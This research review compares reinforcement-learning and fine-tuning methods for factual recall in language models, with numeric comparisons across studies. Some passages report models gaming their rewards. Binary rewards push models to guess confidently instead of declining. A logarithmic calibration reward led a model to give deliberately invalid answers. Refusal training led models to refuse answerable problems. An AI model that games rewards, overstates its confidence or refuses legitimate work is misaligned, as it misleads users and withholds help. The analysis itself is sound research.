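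For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With a list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

The lists could still reveal some answers, since a fact could mention the answer if it did not link it to the question. In a stricter version, the team removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The lists then helped less, but still considerably more than filler. This comparison is better evidence for spreading activation, the theory of memory that inspired Ma and Hewitt, than their own experiment, because it varies the content of the text but not its length.

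### False statements in the trace

A trace can also contain false facts. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Some of this difference must come from question difficulty, because a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The team therefore also compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate in traces with false facts against its success rate in traces with only true facts, and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean that false facts made no difference.

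But noise can also lower the slope, and some of these success rates come from as few as ten traces. Suppose false facts had no effect, the true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and every measured rate came from ten traces. An ordinary fitted line would still have a slope of about 0.83. Many of the real groups were probably larger, so noise may not explain the whole effect, but the slopes make the harm from false facts look more certain than it is.

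The team also calculated how accurate the model would be if it could select its best traces:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

This is a simulation and would not be very useful as a product, because a system that can check every fact by web search could also look up the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding true statements during training instead, which is what Li and Ng's FSPO does.

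### Why reasoning widens pass@k and training mostly does not

Gekhman and colleagues kept the weights fixed and tested the effect of adding a reasoning trace. Yang and colleagues instead compared models before and after reinforcement learning, without a trace, and found that the pass@k curves came close together at 256 samples. These results need not conflict, because reasoning appears to let a model produce new answers, while reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of answers it could already produce.

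Traces can help when many samples are drawn, because each answer follows a different trace. Suppose a model names the right composer in 0.1% of its direct answers. Its pass@100 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Then suppose that one trace in twenty mentions a related fact that raises the chance of a right answer to 50%, and the other traces don't help. The average chance is now about 2.5%, and pass@100 is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%, though a single answer will still almost always be wrong. Training on direct answers, by contrast, most often corrects answers to questions that the model already got right in a fair share of samples. For those questions, 256 samples would usually have included a right answer without the training.

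Reinforcement learning does not necessarily raise pass@k, even in a model that reasons before answering. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve counting problems step by step. Single-sample accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, but pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, was 98% before training and about 96% after. A starting score of 98% left almost no room for an increase. The same measurement on factual questions, with reasoning on before and after training, would be more informative.

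### What changed in GPT-OSS-20B's traces

Ma and Hewitt trained a model to reason about facts, so its traces should show whether the reasoning improved. These are the average lengths in tokens:

| Test | Original | Reasoning-SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 94 | 104 | 107 |
| Natural Questions | 91 | 95 | 104 |
| HotpotQA | 161 | 172 | 188 |
| SimpleQA | 125 | 136 | 149 |
| StrategyQA | 43 | 44 | 52 |

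Reinforcement learning made the traces 13% to 21% longer, but length is unlikely to explain the gain. On TriviaQA, Reasoning-SFT lengthened the traces almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but produced only slightly more than a third of the improvement in Ex-Recall. Thirteen extra tokens also add little computation.

Traces that ended in a right answer were much shorter than those that ended in a wrong one. On TriviaQA, the original model's traces averaged 41 tokens for right answers and 174 for wrong ones. After training, the averages were 55 and 227. The model may write more when a question is hard, so this difference doesn't show that long traces cause mistakes.

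Ma and Hewitt report that on questions only the trained model answered correctly, it often stated the correct answer earlier in the trace, without reasoning more deeply. For the question about *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model suggested Rabindranath Tagore, switched to a supposed Pakistani writer called Abdul Hamid, and repeated that name before giving it as the answer. The trained model's trace contained only Rudyard Kipling's name.

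When asked about Canada's first woman prime minister, the original model wrote that Canada had never had one. The trained model immediately named Kim Campbell, noted that she served in 1993, and gave her name as the answer. In a third example, the trained model did search at length, considering Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia as the location of a dam before correctly settling on Mexico.

Ma and Hewitt argue that answering earlier can still be better reasoning, because the model may have detected that no further reasoning was needed. A simpler explanation is that training changed which answer the model produces first, as it did in the models that Yang and colleagues trained without traces. To test this, researchers could make the trained model answer with an empty trace. The original model scored 45.2% on TriviaQA that way. If the trained model scored about ten points higher, its gain would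 not depend on the trace.

The training also affected more than recall. Although the model had practised only trivia, its score on MATH without the step-by-step cue rose significantly, from 80.9% to 83.9%. With the cue, it scored 80.4% both before and after training, so the improvement does not appear under every prompt.

Ying and colleagues' results suggest that training can make a model less dependent on its reasoning trace. Before training, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA score from 50.9% to 60.1%. After ordinary GRPO, the model scored 61.4% when it answered directly and 61.2% when it reasoned. On Bamboogle, a multi-hop test, the trained model still scored only 16.8% without reasoning and 40.8% with it. Reasoning apparently no longer helped the model recall single facts, but still helped it combine them. This may not generalize, because the prompts included retrieved facts and Qwen2.5-7B's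 direct answers hardly improved in the same experiment.

### Fresh samples and negative feedback

Yang and colleagues found that rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) produced less than half the gain of reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to negative feedback, which RFT lacks.

Zhang and colleagues reach a different conclusion from their PopQA experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B in six ways on the same 731 questions and tested each version on the same 208:

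| Method | Learns from | Draws new samples | Uses wrong answers | Score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | Never | No | 0.96% | 2 |
| Static RFT | Its own answers | Once, at the start | No | 2.40% | 5 |
| Iterated RFT | Its own answers | For every batch | No | 9.62% | 20 |
| Offline GRPO | Its own answers | Once, at the start | Yes | 3.37% | 7 |
| Epoch-refresh GRPO | Its own answers | Once per pass | Yes | 7.69% | 16 |
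| Online GRPO | Its own answers | Before every update | Yes | 10.1% | 21 |

Fresh samples added 7.2 points to RFT (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.5) and 6.7 points to GRPO (2.9 to 11.1). Negative feedback from wrong answers seemed to add almost nothing, since online GRPO beat iterated RFT by a single question. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 3.9 points in favour of RFT to 4.8 points in favour of GRPO, so negative feedback could still account for almost half of GRPO's gain.

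Fresh samples help because an improved model finds answers it used to miss. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 samples per question. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right, about 15% of these groups will contain a right answer. If training on other questions then raises that chance to 5%, 56% of new groups will contain one. Samples drawn at the start of training would still reflect the original 1%.

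There is also a mathematical reason why negative feedback may add little when the samples are fresh. For each sampled answer y, training changes the weights in proportion to the reward times ∇log π(y), the direction that makes y more probable. If every answer received the same reward b, the average change would be

Σ π(y) × b × ∇log π(y) = b × ∇ Σ π(y) = b × ∇1 = 0

Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, making right answers more likely makes wrong ones less likely. GRPO also gives wrong answers a negative score by subtracting the group's average from every reward. For the same reason, this subtraction does not change the direction of the average update.

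Subtracting the average reward reduces noise. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, RFT trains with full weight on each of the nine right answers, while GRPO gives each an advantage of +0.1, or about +0.33 after division by the standard deviation.

The argument applies only if the samples come from the current model and every correct answer counts equally. Yang and colleagues' version of RFT met neither condition. It drew new samples once per pass, at most 15 times, whereas their GRPO runs on the larger datasets drew them about 600 times. It also kept only one correct answer per question, so a question the model answered correctly five times out of five counted as much as one it answered correctly once.

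Chaudhry's experiment also compares the two methods, on counting rather than recall, but with an unusually careful design. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses before training, used three random seeds per method, and tried nine settings for each version of single-round RFT but only one for GRPO. With 73 training problems that the original model sometimes solved, GRPO raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8%. RFT reached only 66.9% with one set of samples, and 70.1% after three rounds with new samples in the second and third. GRPO's remaining lead could come from drawing new samples 300 times or from also learning from wrong answers.

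Across the three studies, RFT came closer to GRPO the more often it drew new samples:

| Study | Task | Sets of samples in RFT | RFT's gain as a share of GRPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PopQA | About 140 | 95% |
| Yang and colleagues | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA | Up to 15 | 43% |
| Chaudhry | Counting problems | 3 | 27% |

Negative feedback without fresh samples helped little in either study of factual recall. Offline GRPO scored 3.37%, and DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, added only one point on average. The studies differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

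Results from other tasks are mixed. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on correct samples was competitive with GRPO on reasoning problems. They traced GRPO's main advantage to ignoring questions for which every sampled answer was wrong. *Is it RL or Data?* gives less support to such filtering, since RFT did no better when Chaudhry removed the problems the original model always or never solved.

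*Aletheia* (2026) describes a similar experiment with models that check computer code. Although the model drew new samples after every update, training on all its correct answers gave a score of only 51.2. Limiting them to five per question raised it to 67.2. The paper attributes the problem to overfitting on easy questions, which supply the most correct answers, and sees this as a sign that training needs wrong answers. The gain from this simple limit suggests that much of the problem was too much weight on easy questions.

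Researchers could largely settle the disagreement by repeating Yang and colleagues' Natural Questions experiment with a version of RFT that draws new samples for every batch and keeps all the right answers. Llama originally reached 36.7% with RFT and 46.4% with GRPO. If the new version came close to 46%, better sampling would explain the gap, but if it stayed near 37%, GRPO's training on wrong answers would have to contribute to it.

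The 3,300 test questions would be enough to compare the two models. If the models differed on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points, compared with more than 4 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A further training run could leave out questions that the model got right in every sample, to separate the effect of negative feedback from the effect of training less on easy questions. Each version would need several random seeds.

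### Why imitating reference answers works less well

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model the right answer to every training question, yet it improves recall much less than reinforcement learning does and sometimes makes recall worse. One reason may be that many of these answers are new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) reported that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts made it give wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly before. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause.

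Researchers asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, to find facts that it always got right (known) or never got right (unknown). They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the team trained the model only on known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%, so the damage came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

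To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names. After the model learned a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. With codes, accuracy dropped by at most 4 points, even though the model had learned just as many facts. A lack of storage space or a general habit of answering without knowing would not easily explain this difference.

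Their explanation is interference between similar names. In a simplified model of memory, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of each possible answer to the question of where Milan is:

change in score = learning rate × effect on that answer × similarity between Bergadena and Milan

The similarity is the dot product of the two names' internal representations. Because Bergadena resembles the name of a real city, the new fact also pushes Milan's answer towards Greece. A random code has little in common with Milan, so it has little effect. In another experiment with 10,000 facts and four types of name, forgetting rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more similar to those of real cities.

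Reinforcement learning should cause less interference of this kind, because it can reinforce only answers the model itself has produced. It also usually includes a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kaplan and colleagues tested a related remedy, self-distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities during SFT. It reduced the drop on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. But they did not test reinforcement learning, and the penalties in the recall experiments were weak.

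Interference doesn't explain every poor SFT result. After one pass through the data, Ma and Hewitt's plain SFT left GPT-OSS-20B scoring about 19 points lower than when it answered directly before SFT. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on known facts was still rising or near its peak after one pass, so Ma and Hewitt's training setup may have been at fault. Yang and colleagues' SFT models mostly kept or slightly improved their scores. Their main problem was that memorizing the training answers did little to help them answer other questions.

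Avoiding unfamiliar answers is not enough to match reinforcement learning. Static RFT trains a model only on correct answers it has already produced. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it led to three more correct test answers than SFT, while online GRPO led to 19 more than SFT.

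## Whether the reward pays for guessing, and what else the training costs

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, so its effect on questions a model can't answer depends on how much reward "I don't know" receives. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Ma and Hewitt, it receives no more than a wrong answer. A model trained this way could recall more facts and also stop saying "I don't know" when it can't answer.

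### The expected reward for a guess

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right if it answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else,

expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected reward for declining = 0

Since p can't be negative, guessing is never worse than declining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that gives "Australia" a 2% chance should still say "Australia" rather than decline.

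*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test counting only right answers gives a developer no reason to prefer a model that declines over one that guesses. Exact match, the recall score and plain judged accuracy all count only right answers. SimpleQA's F-score penalizes guessing a little. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its F-score is F = 2C / (A + N), and one more guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above F/2. For GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4, a guess therefore raised the expected score if its chance of being right was above about 19%.

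A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs c and declining still earns 0, answering is worthwhile when

p − c × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when c = 1, where its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. It should decline when c = 3, because the expected reward for answering would be 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6.

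The model doesn't need to calculate any of this, because GRPO's comparison within each group produces the same effect. Suppose eight answers to the bungee question include "New Zealand" twice, "Australia" three times and "I don't know" three times. These are the advantages:

| Answer | No penalty (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | +0.75 | +1.125 | +1.875 |
| I don't know | −0.25 | +0.125 | +0.875 |
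| Australia | −0.25 | −0.875 | −2.125 |

Training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer when wrong answers carry no penalty. With a penalty of c for each wrong answer, training makes "I don't know" more likely whenever c times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones.

The half credit in Ma and Hewitt's reward also encourages listing several guesses. A model with ten guesses, each with an 8% chance of being right, would earn 0.08 on average by naming one and 0.4 by naming all ten. Their trained model usually gave short answers when it was right, but the published scores don't show whether it listed guesses when it was unsure.

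### Refusals of unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models refuse questions that have no answer. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using PPO and a reward of 1 or 0. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

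To get unanswerable questions, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ordinary problems, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. Two of the researchers checked 300 rewritten problems and judged about 87% to be unanswerable. The team also used 600 unanswerable word problems written by people and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from the SelfAware dataset, such as where all aliens are located.

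Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the human-written problems before training and 8% afterwards. But even before training, the models refused on average at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions.

The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The table compares training on this mix with standard training. The last column averages five mathematics tests, and all figures are percentages.

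| Model | Refusals, human-written problems | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |

The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions, but their mathematics scores fell by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model barely changed with a 10% share, but with a 30% share it refused about nine in ten of these questions.

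The reward explains the accuracy loss, because a model that can't tell which problems are flawed can score higher by refusing sound ones too. If a tenth of the problems are flawed, refusing earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.9 times the model's chance of solving a sound problem, so refusing earns more whenever that chance is below about 11%. If half are flawed, the model earns the most by refusing everything. This fits the results, since Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25% when half the problems were flawed.

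Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, citing the transfer from mathematics to factual questions. The SelfAware results are weaker evidence than they look. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, and the team didn't test whether the models also refuse factual questions that do have answers.

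Recognizing that a question has no known answer is also different from recognizing that the model doesn't know the answer. Nobody knows where all aliens are, but a SimpleQA question has an answer that the model may or may not have stored. This training gave no reward for refusing an answerable question, so it still favoured guessing whenever the model recognized that a question was answerable.

### Penalizing wrong answers to factual questions

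Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty to ordinary factual questions in *TruthRL*. A right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, which corresponds to c = 1 and a threshold of 50%. They compared this three-way reward with a binary one that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

They trained with GRPO on a question set called CRAG and tested on three others as well. The paper's best-known result, a drop in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which the model could read retrieved documents. They also ran closed-book tests. Each cell below gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers, in that order:

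| Model and test | Before training | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 27.7 / 60.1 / 12.2 | 31.9 / 67.8 / 0.3 | 23.5 / 25.0 / 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 24.6 / 60.7 / 14.7 | 34.1 / 65.3 / 0.6 | 22.5 / 12.7 / 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 43.9 / 49.2 / 6.9 | 47.4 / 52.6 / 0.0 | 43.8 / 30.9 / 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 / 12.1 | 40.2 / 59.8 / 0.0 | 33.2 / 18.9 / 47.9 |

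The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. It produced more right answers in all four cases, and also more wrong ones.

On Natural Questions, nearly all of the rise in overall accuracy came from the models attempting more questions. Llama answered 47.2% of attempted questions correctly before training and 47.4% afterwards, while Qwen went from 31.5% to 32.0%. The models may still have improved somewhat, because the questions they used to decline were probably harder than average. On HotpotQA, accuracy on attempted questions rose by 5.5 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama.

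The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 18 to 48 points compared with the untrained models. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, and Llama's by less than a point on each. Accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than under the binary reward. Most of the withheld answers would have been wrong. On Natural Questions, for example, Qwen declined to answer 51.2 points more often than under the binary reward and gave 8.4 points fewer right answers, so about one in six of the answers it withheld would have been right.

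Even after this training, the model was still imperfect at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Qwen gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on Natural Questions, so it would have earned a higher reward by declining every question. R-Tuning is a simpler method that uses SFT with "I don't know" as the target for questions the model failed in all 256 samples. It scored marginally better on Natural Questions by the same reward, but it reduced Qwen's right answers to 11.7%.

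Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. If declining earns a and a wrong answer costs 1, the threshold becomes (1 + a) / 2. They ran this test on CRAG with Llama and retrieved documents:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the largest difference between right and wrong answers. That result is unsurprising, since a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize this difference. If a user values an "I don't know" at half a right answer, the +0.5 setting scores higher, with 51.6 points to 49.2. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

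Rewarding abstention may also interfere with the gains in recall. Yang and colleagues' most useful training questions were those the model always failed at first, and it could learn from them only because it kept guessing. With a penalty for wrong answers, most groups of answers to such questions have a negative average reward, so training pushes the model towards "I don't know". If all the answers in a group are refusals, the model learns nothing more from the question. This could explain part of the accuracy gap between the two rewards. Training for recall first and adding the penalty later might help, but none of these teams tried it.

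Some other methods, such as Li and Ng's step-level reward, reward factual accuracy inside the reasoning trace. Yang and colleagues describe KnowRL (2025) as having the same aim. Checking the trace can discourage false statements in the reasoning, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess unless the reward for the final answer also changes.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

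reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 with 90% confidence but only 0.04 with 20%.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²]

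The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, its true chance of being right. It is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A guess still has a small expected reward, but only if the model reports low confidence in it.

Other scoring rules can reward deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small guessing game, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer and had an accuracy of 0%, compared with 34.4% for the Brier version. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse, but it did slightly worse than the Brier version. Rewarding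 calibration alone led a model to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

Their main experiment used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which the team had sometimes removed the relevant ones, so this was not closed-book training. They then tested the model on TriviaQA and SimpleQA without any documents. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is 0 for perfect calibration:

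| Test | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, with paragraphs | 39.7, 0.53 | 63.0, 0.37 | 62.1, 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8, 0.37 | 62.2, 0.38 | 60.8, 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 13.5, 0.81 | 12.4, 0.88 | 12.1, 0.34 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration. Models trained with it were 0.3 to 1.4 points less accurate than models trained for correctness alone, a difference within the margin of error on each test.

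On all three tests, the ECE of the model trained with the correctness reward matched its error rate to two decimal places, as it would for a model that always claimed to be 100% sure. Its confidence therefore carried practically no information about whether an answer was right. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, it named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also named the wrong person, but with 25% confidence.

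Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration, but their results support only the weaker claim that it fails to correct poor calibration. The untrained model was already about 95% confident on average, and its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over six tests outside the training task, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46 for this model, but stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. The team also obtained the confidence figures in different ways. The prompt asked the untrained model for its confidence, while the model trained for correctness had to complete a sentence about its confidence after answering.

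RLCR's calibration was much worse on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA. An ECE of 0.34 with an accuracy of 12.1% suggests an average confidence of about 46%, so the model was still very overconfident on the hardest questions. Its real accuracy may have been lower, because Damani and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge, which may have accepted some wrong answers. Yang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge and measured 4.2% on SimpleQA for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

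A stated confidence is more flexible than a trained habit of declining, because users can choose their own threshold after training. Someone who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good could ignore every answer with a stated confidence below 75%. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. On HotpotQA its ECE was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. However, they measured this with a prompt that told the model never to abstain, so we can infer little from the comparison about how well it would have declined.

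### Confident errors in the recall experiments

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ma and Hewitt report how often their models declined to answer or how well calibrated they were. Ma and Hewitt mention calibration when discussing the reasoning traces but did not measure it. Yang and colleagues adapted their judge's instructions from SimpleQA's and reduced the three grades to two, correct and incorrect, so the judge had no way to record an abstention. Their accuracy gains therefore don't show how often the models made confident errors.

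It is possible to estimate when wrong answers would have increased. Every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so

change in wrong answers = fall in abstentions − gain in right answers

Llama gained 16.2 points on Natural Questions in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In Wei and colleagues' closed-book test, the same model declined to answer 6.9% of Natural Questions items before training. Even if Yang and colleagues' training eliminated abstentions, wrong answers would have fallen by about 9 points. For Qwen, wrong answers would have barely changed, because a gain of 12.7 points would have come with a loss of 12.2 points of abstention. These estimates are rough, because the two teams used different prompts and judges. Yang and colleagues prompted for a single entity and didn't mention declining, so their models may have rarely declined even before training.

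The risk is greater on SimpleQA, where training produced no clear gain in right answers, so each abstention it removes becomes a wrong answer. If GPT-OSS-20B had declined a fifth of the questions before Ma and Hewitt's training and none afterwards, wrong answers would have risen by about 19 points while Ex-Recall rose by 0.6. Anyone could check whether this happened by counting the refusals in their published evaluation logs.

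Counting refusals would not be enough to measure confidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer with low or high confidence. Researchers would have to ask both versions of each model, in the same way, how confident they are, or compare how consistently they answer when sampled repeatedly.

### Computing time and longer outputs

The training itself takes fairly little computing time. Yang and colleagues report about 80 hours in total on one machine with eight A100s, a type of Nvidia processor common in AI research, or 640 processor-hours. Divided among the 12 runs in their main comparison, that would be about 53 processor-hours each, but the team also ran other algorithms, larger models and subsets of the data. They don't say whether the total includes the 72-billion-parameter judge, which made tens of millions of checks over the whole project.

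Shi and colleagues' 200 training steps took about 150 A100-hours with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model and about 70 with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Mathematics requires much longer answers than trivia, and the model has to generate every token during training.

Training with a reasoning trace also takes more computation than training without one, because the model generates more tokens per answer. Ma and Hewitt don't report computing time, but their 317,440 sampled answers, with traces of about 100 tokens each, come to roughly 32 million tokens. At five tokens per answer, each of Yang and colleagues' larger runs would come to about 2 million.

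Longer outputs take more compute every time a user asks a question. Ma and Hewitt's training lengthened the traces only modestly, but stating a confidence can add much more. On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness wrote 92 tokens on average, while the RLCR model wrote 249 because it also analysed its own uncertainty before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues instructed the RLCR model to skip this analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and its accuracy was practically unchanged. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of the model trained for correctness, so about 20 extra tokens gave most of the calibration benefit.

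### Effects on other skills

The evidence is mixed on whether training on factual questions makes a model worse at other tasks. Ma and Hewitt's training on TriviaQA did not harm GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics, and its MATH score rose by 3 points without the step-by-step cue. LoRA and the penalty for moving too far from the original model may have helped prevent damage.

Damani and colleagues used no such penalty, and their model lost some mathematical ability. These are its scores, in per cent, before and after training on HotpotQA. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, GPQA contains expert-written science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday reasoning questions.

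| Test | Before | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 80.1 | 86.3 |
| GPQA | 39.5 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

The correctness reward lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 8.2 points, more than chance would easily explain, but the model improved on the easier problems in GSM8K. Training on HotpotQA may have taught it to reason briefly, which is enough for school problems but not for competition ones. Lost mathematical knowledge is a less likely explanation, because it should have lowered both scores. The RLCR model wrote about twice as much on tests outside its training task and lost almost nothing on MATH-500.

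Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can do far more damage. Wei and colleagues trained several versions of a model on CRAG and tested them on GSM8K. The original model scored 83.0%, and the version trained with the three-way reward scored 84.6%. SFT on the reference answers reduced the score to 16.3%, probably because the model had learned to give a short answer without working through the problem. The R-Tuning version scored 2.4% because it declined to answer 91.3% of the problems.

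Some apparent forgetting comes from the way a model presents its answers. Damani and colleagues trained another version of RLCR on mathematics, after a short stage of SFT, and its average accuracy on five other tests, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, fell from 47.8% to 43.8%. They read its outputs and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. When they added a warning to the prompt not to write arbitrary numbers for questions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy rose to 49.8%, higher than before training.

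Yang and colleagues report no tests outside factual question answering. During training, their models gave only short answers without reasoning, so they could have learned to skip the working, which seems to be what ruined the GSM8K score after SFT. Running GSM8K on the trained models with an ordinary prompt would show whether this happened, and running it again with a request to reason step by step would show whether a prompt could undo it.
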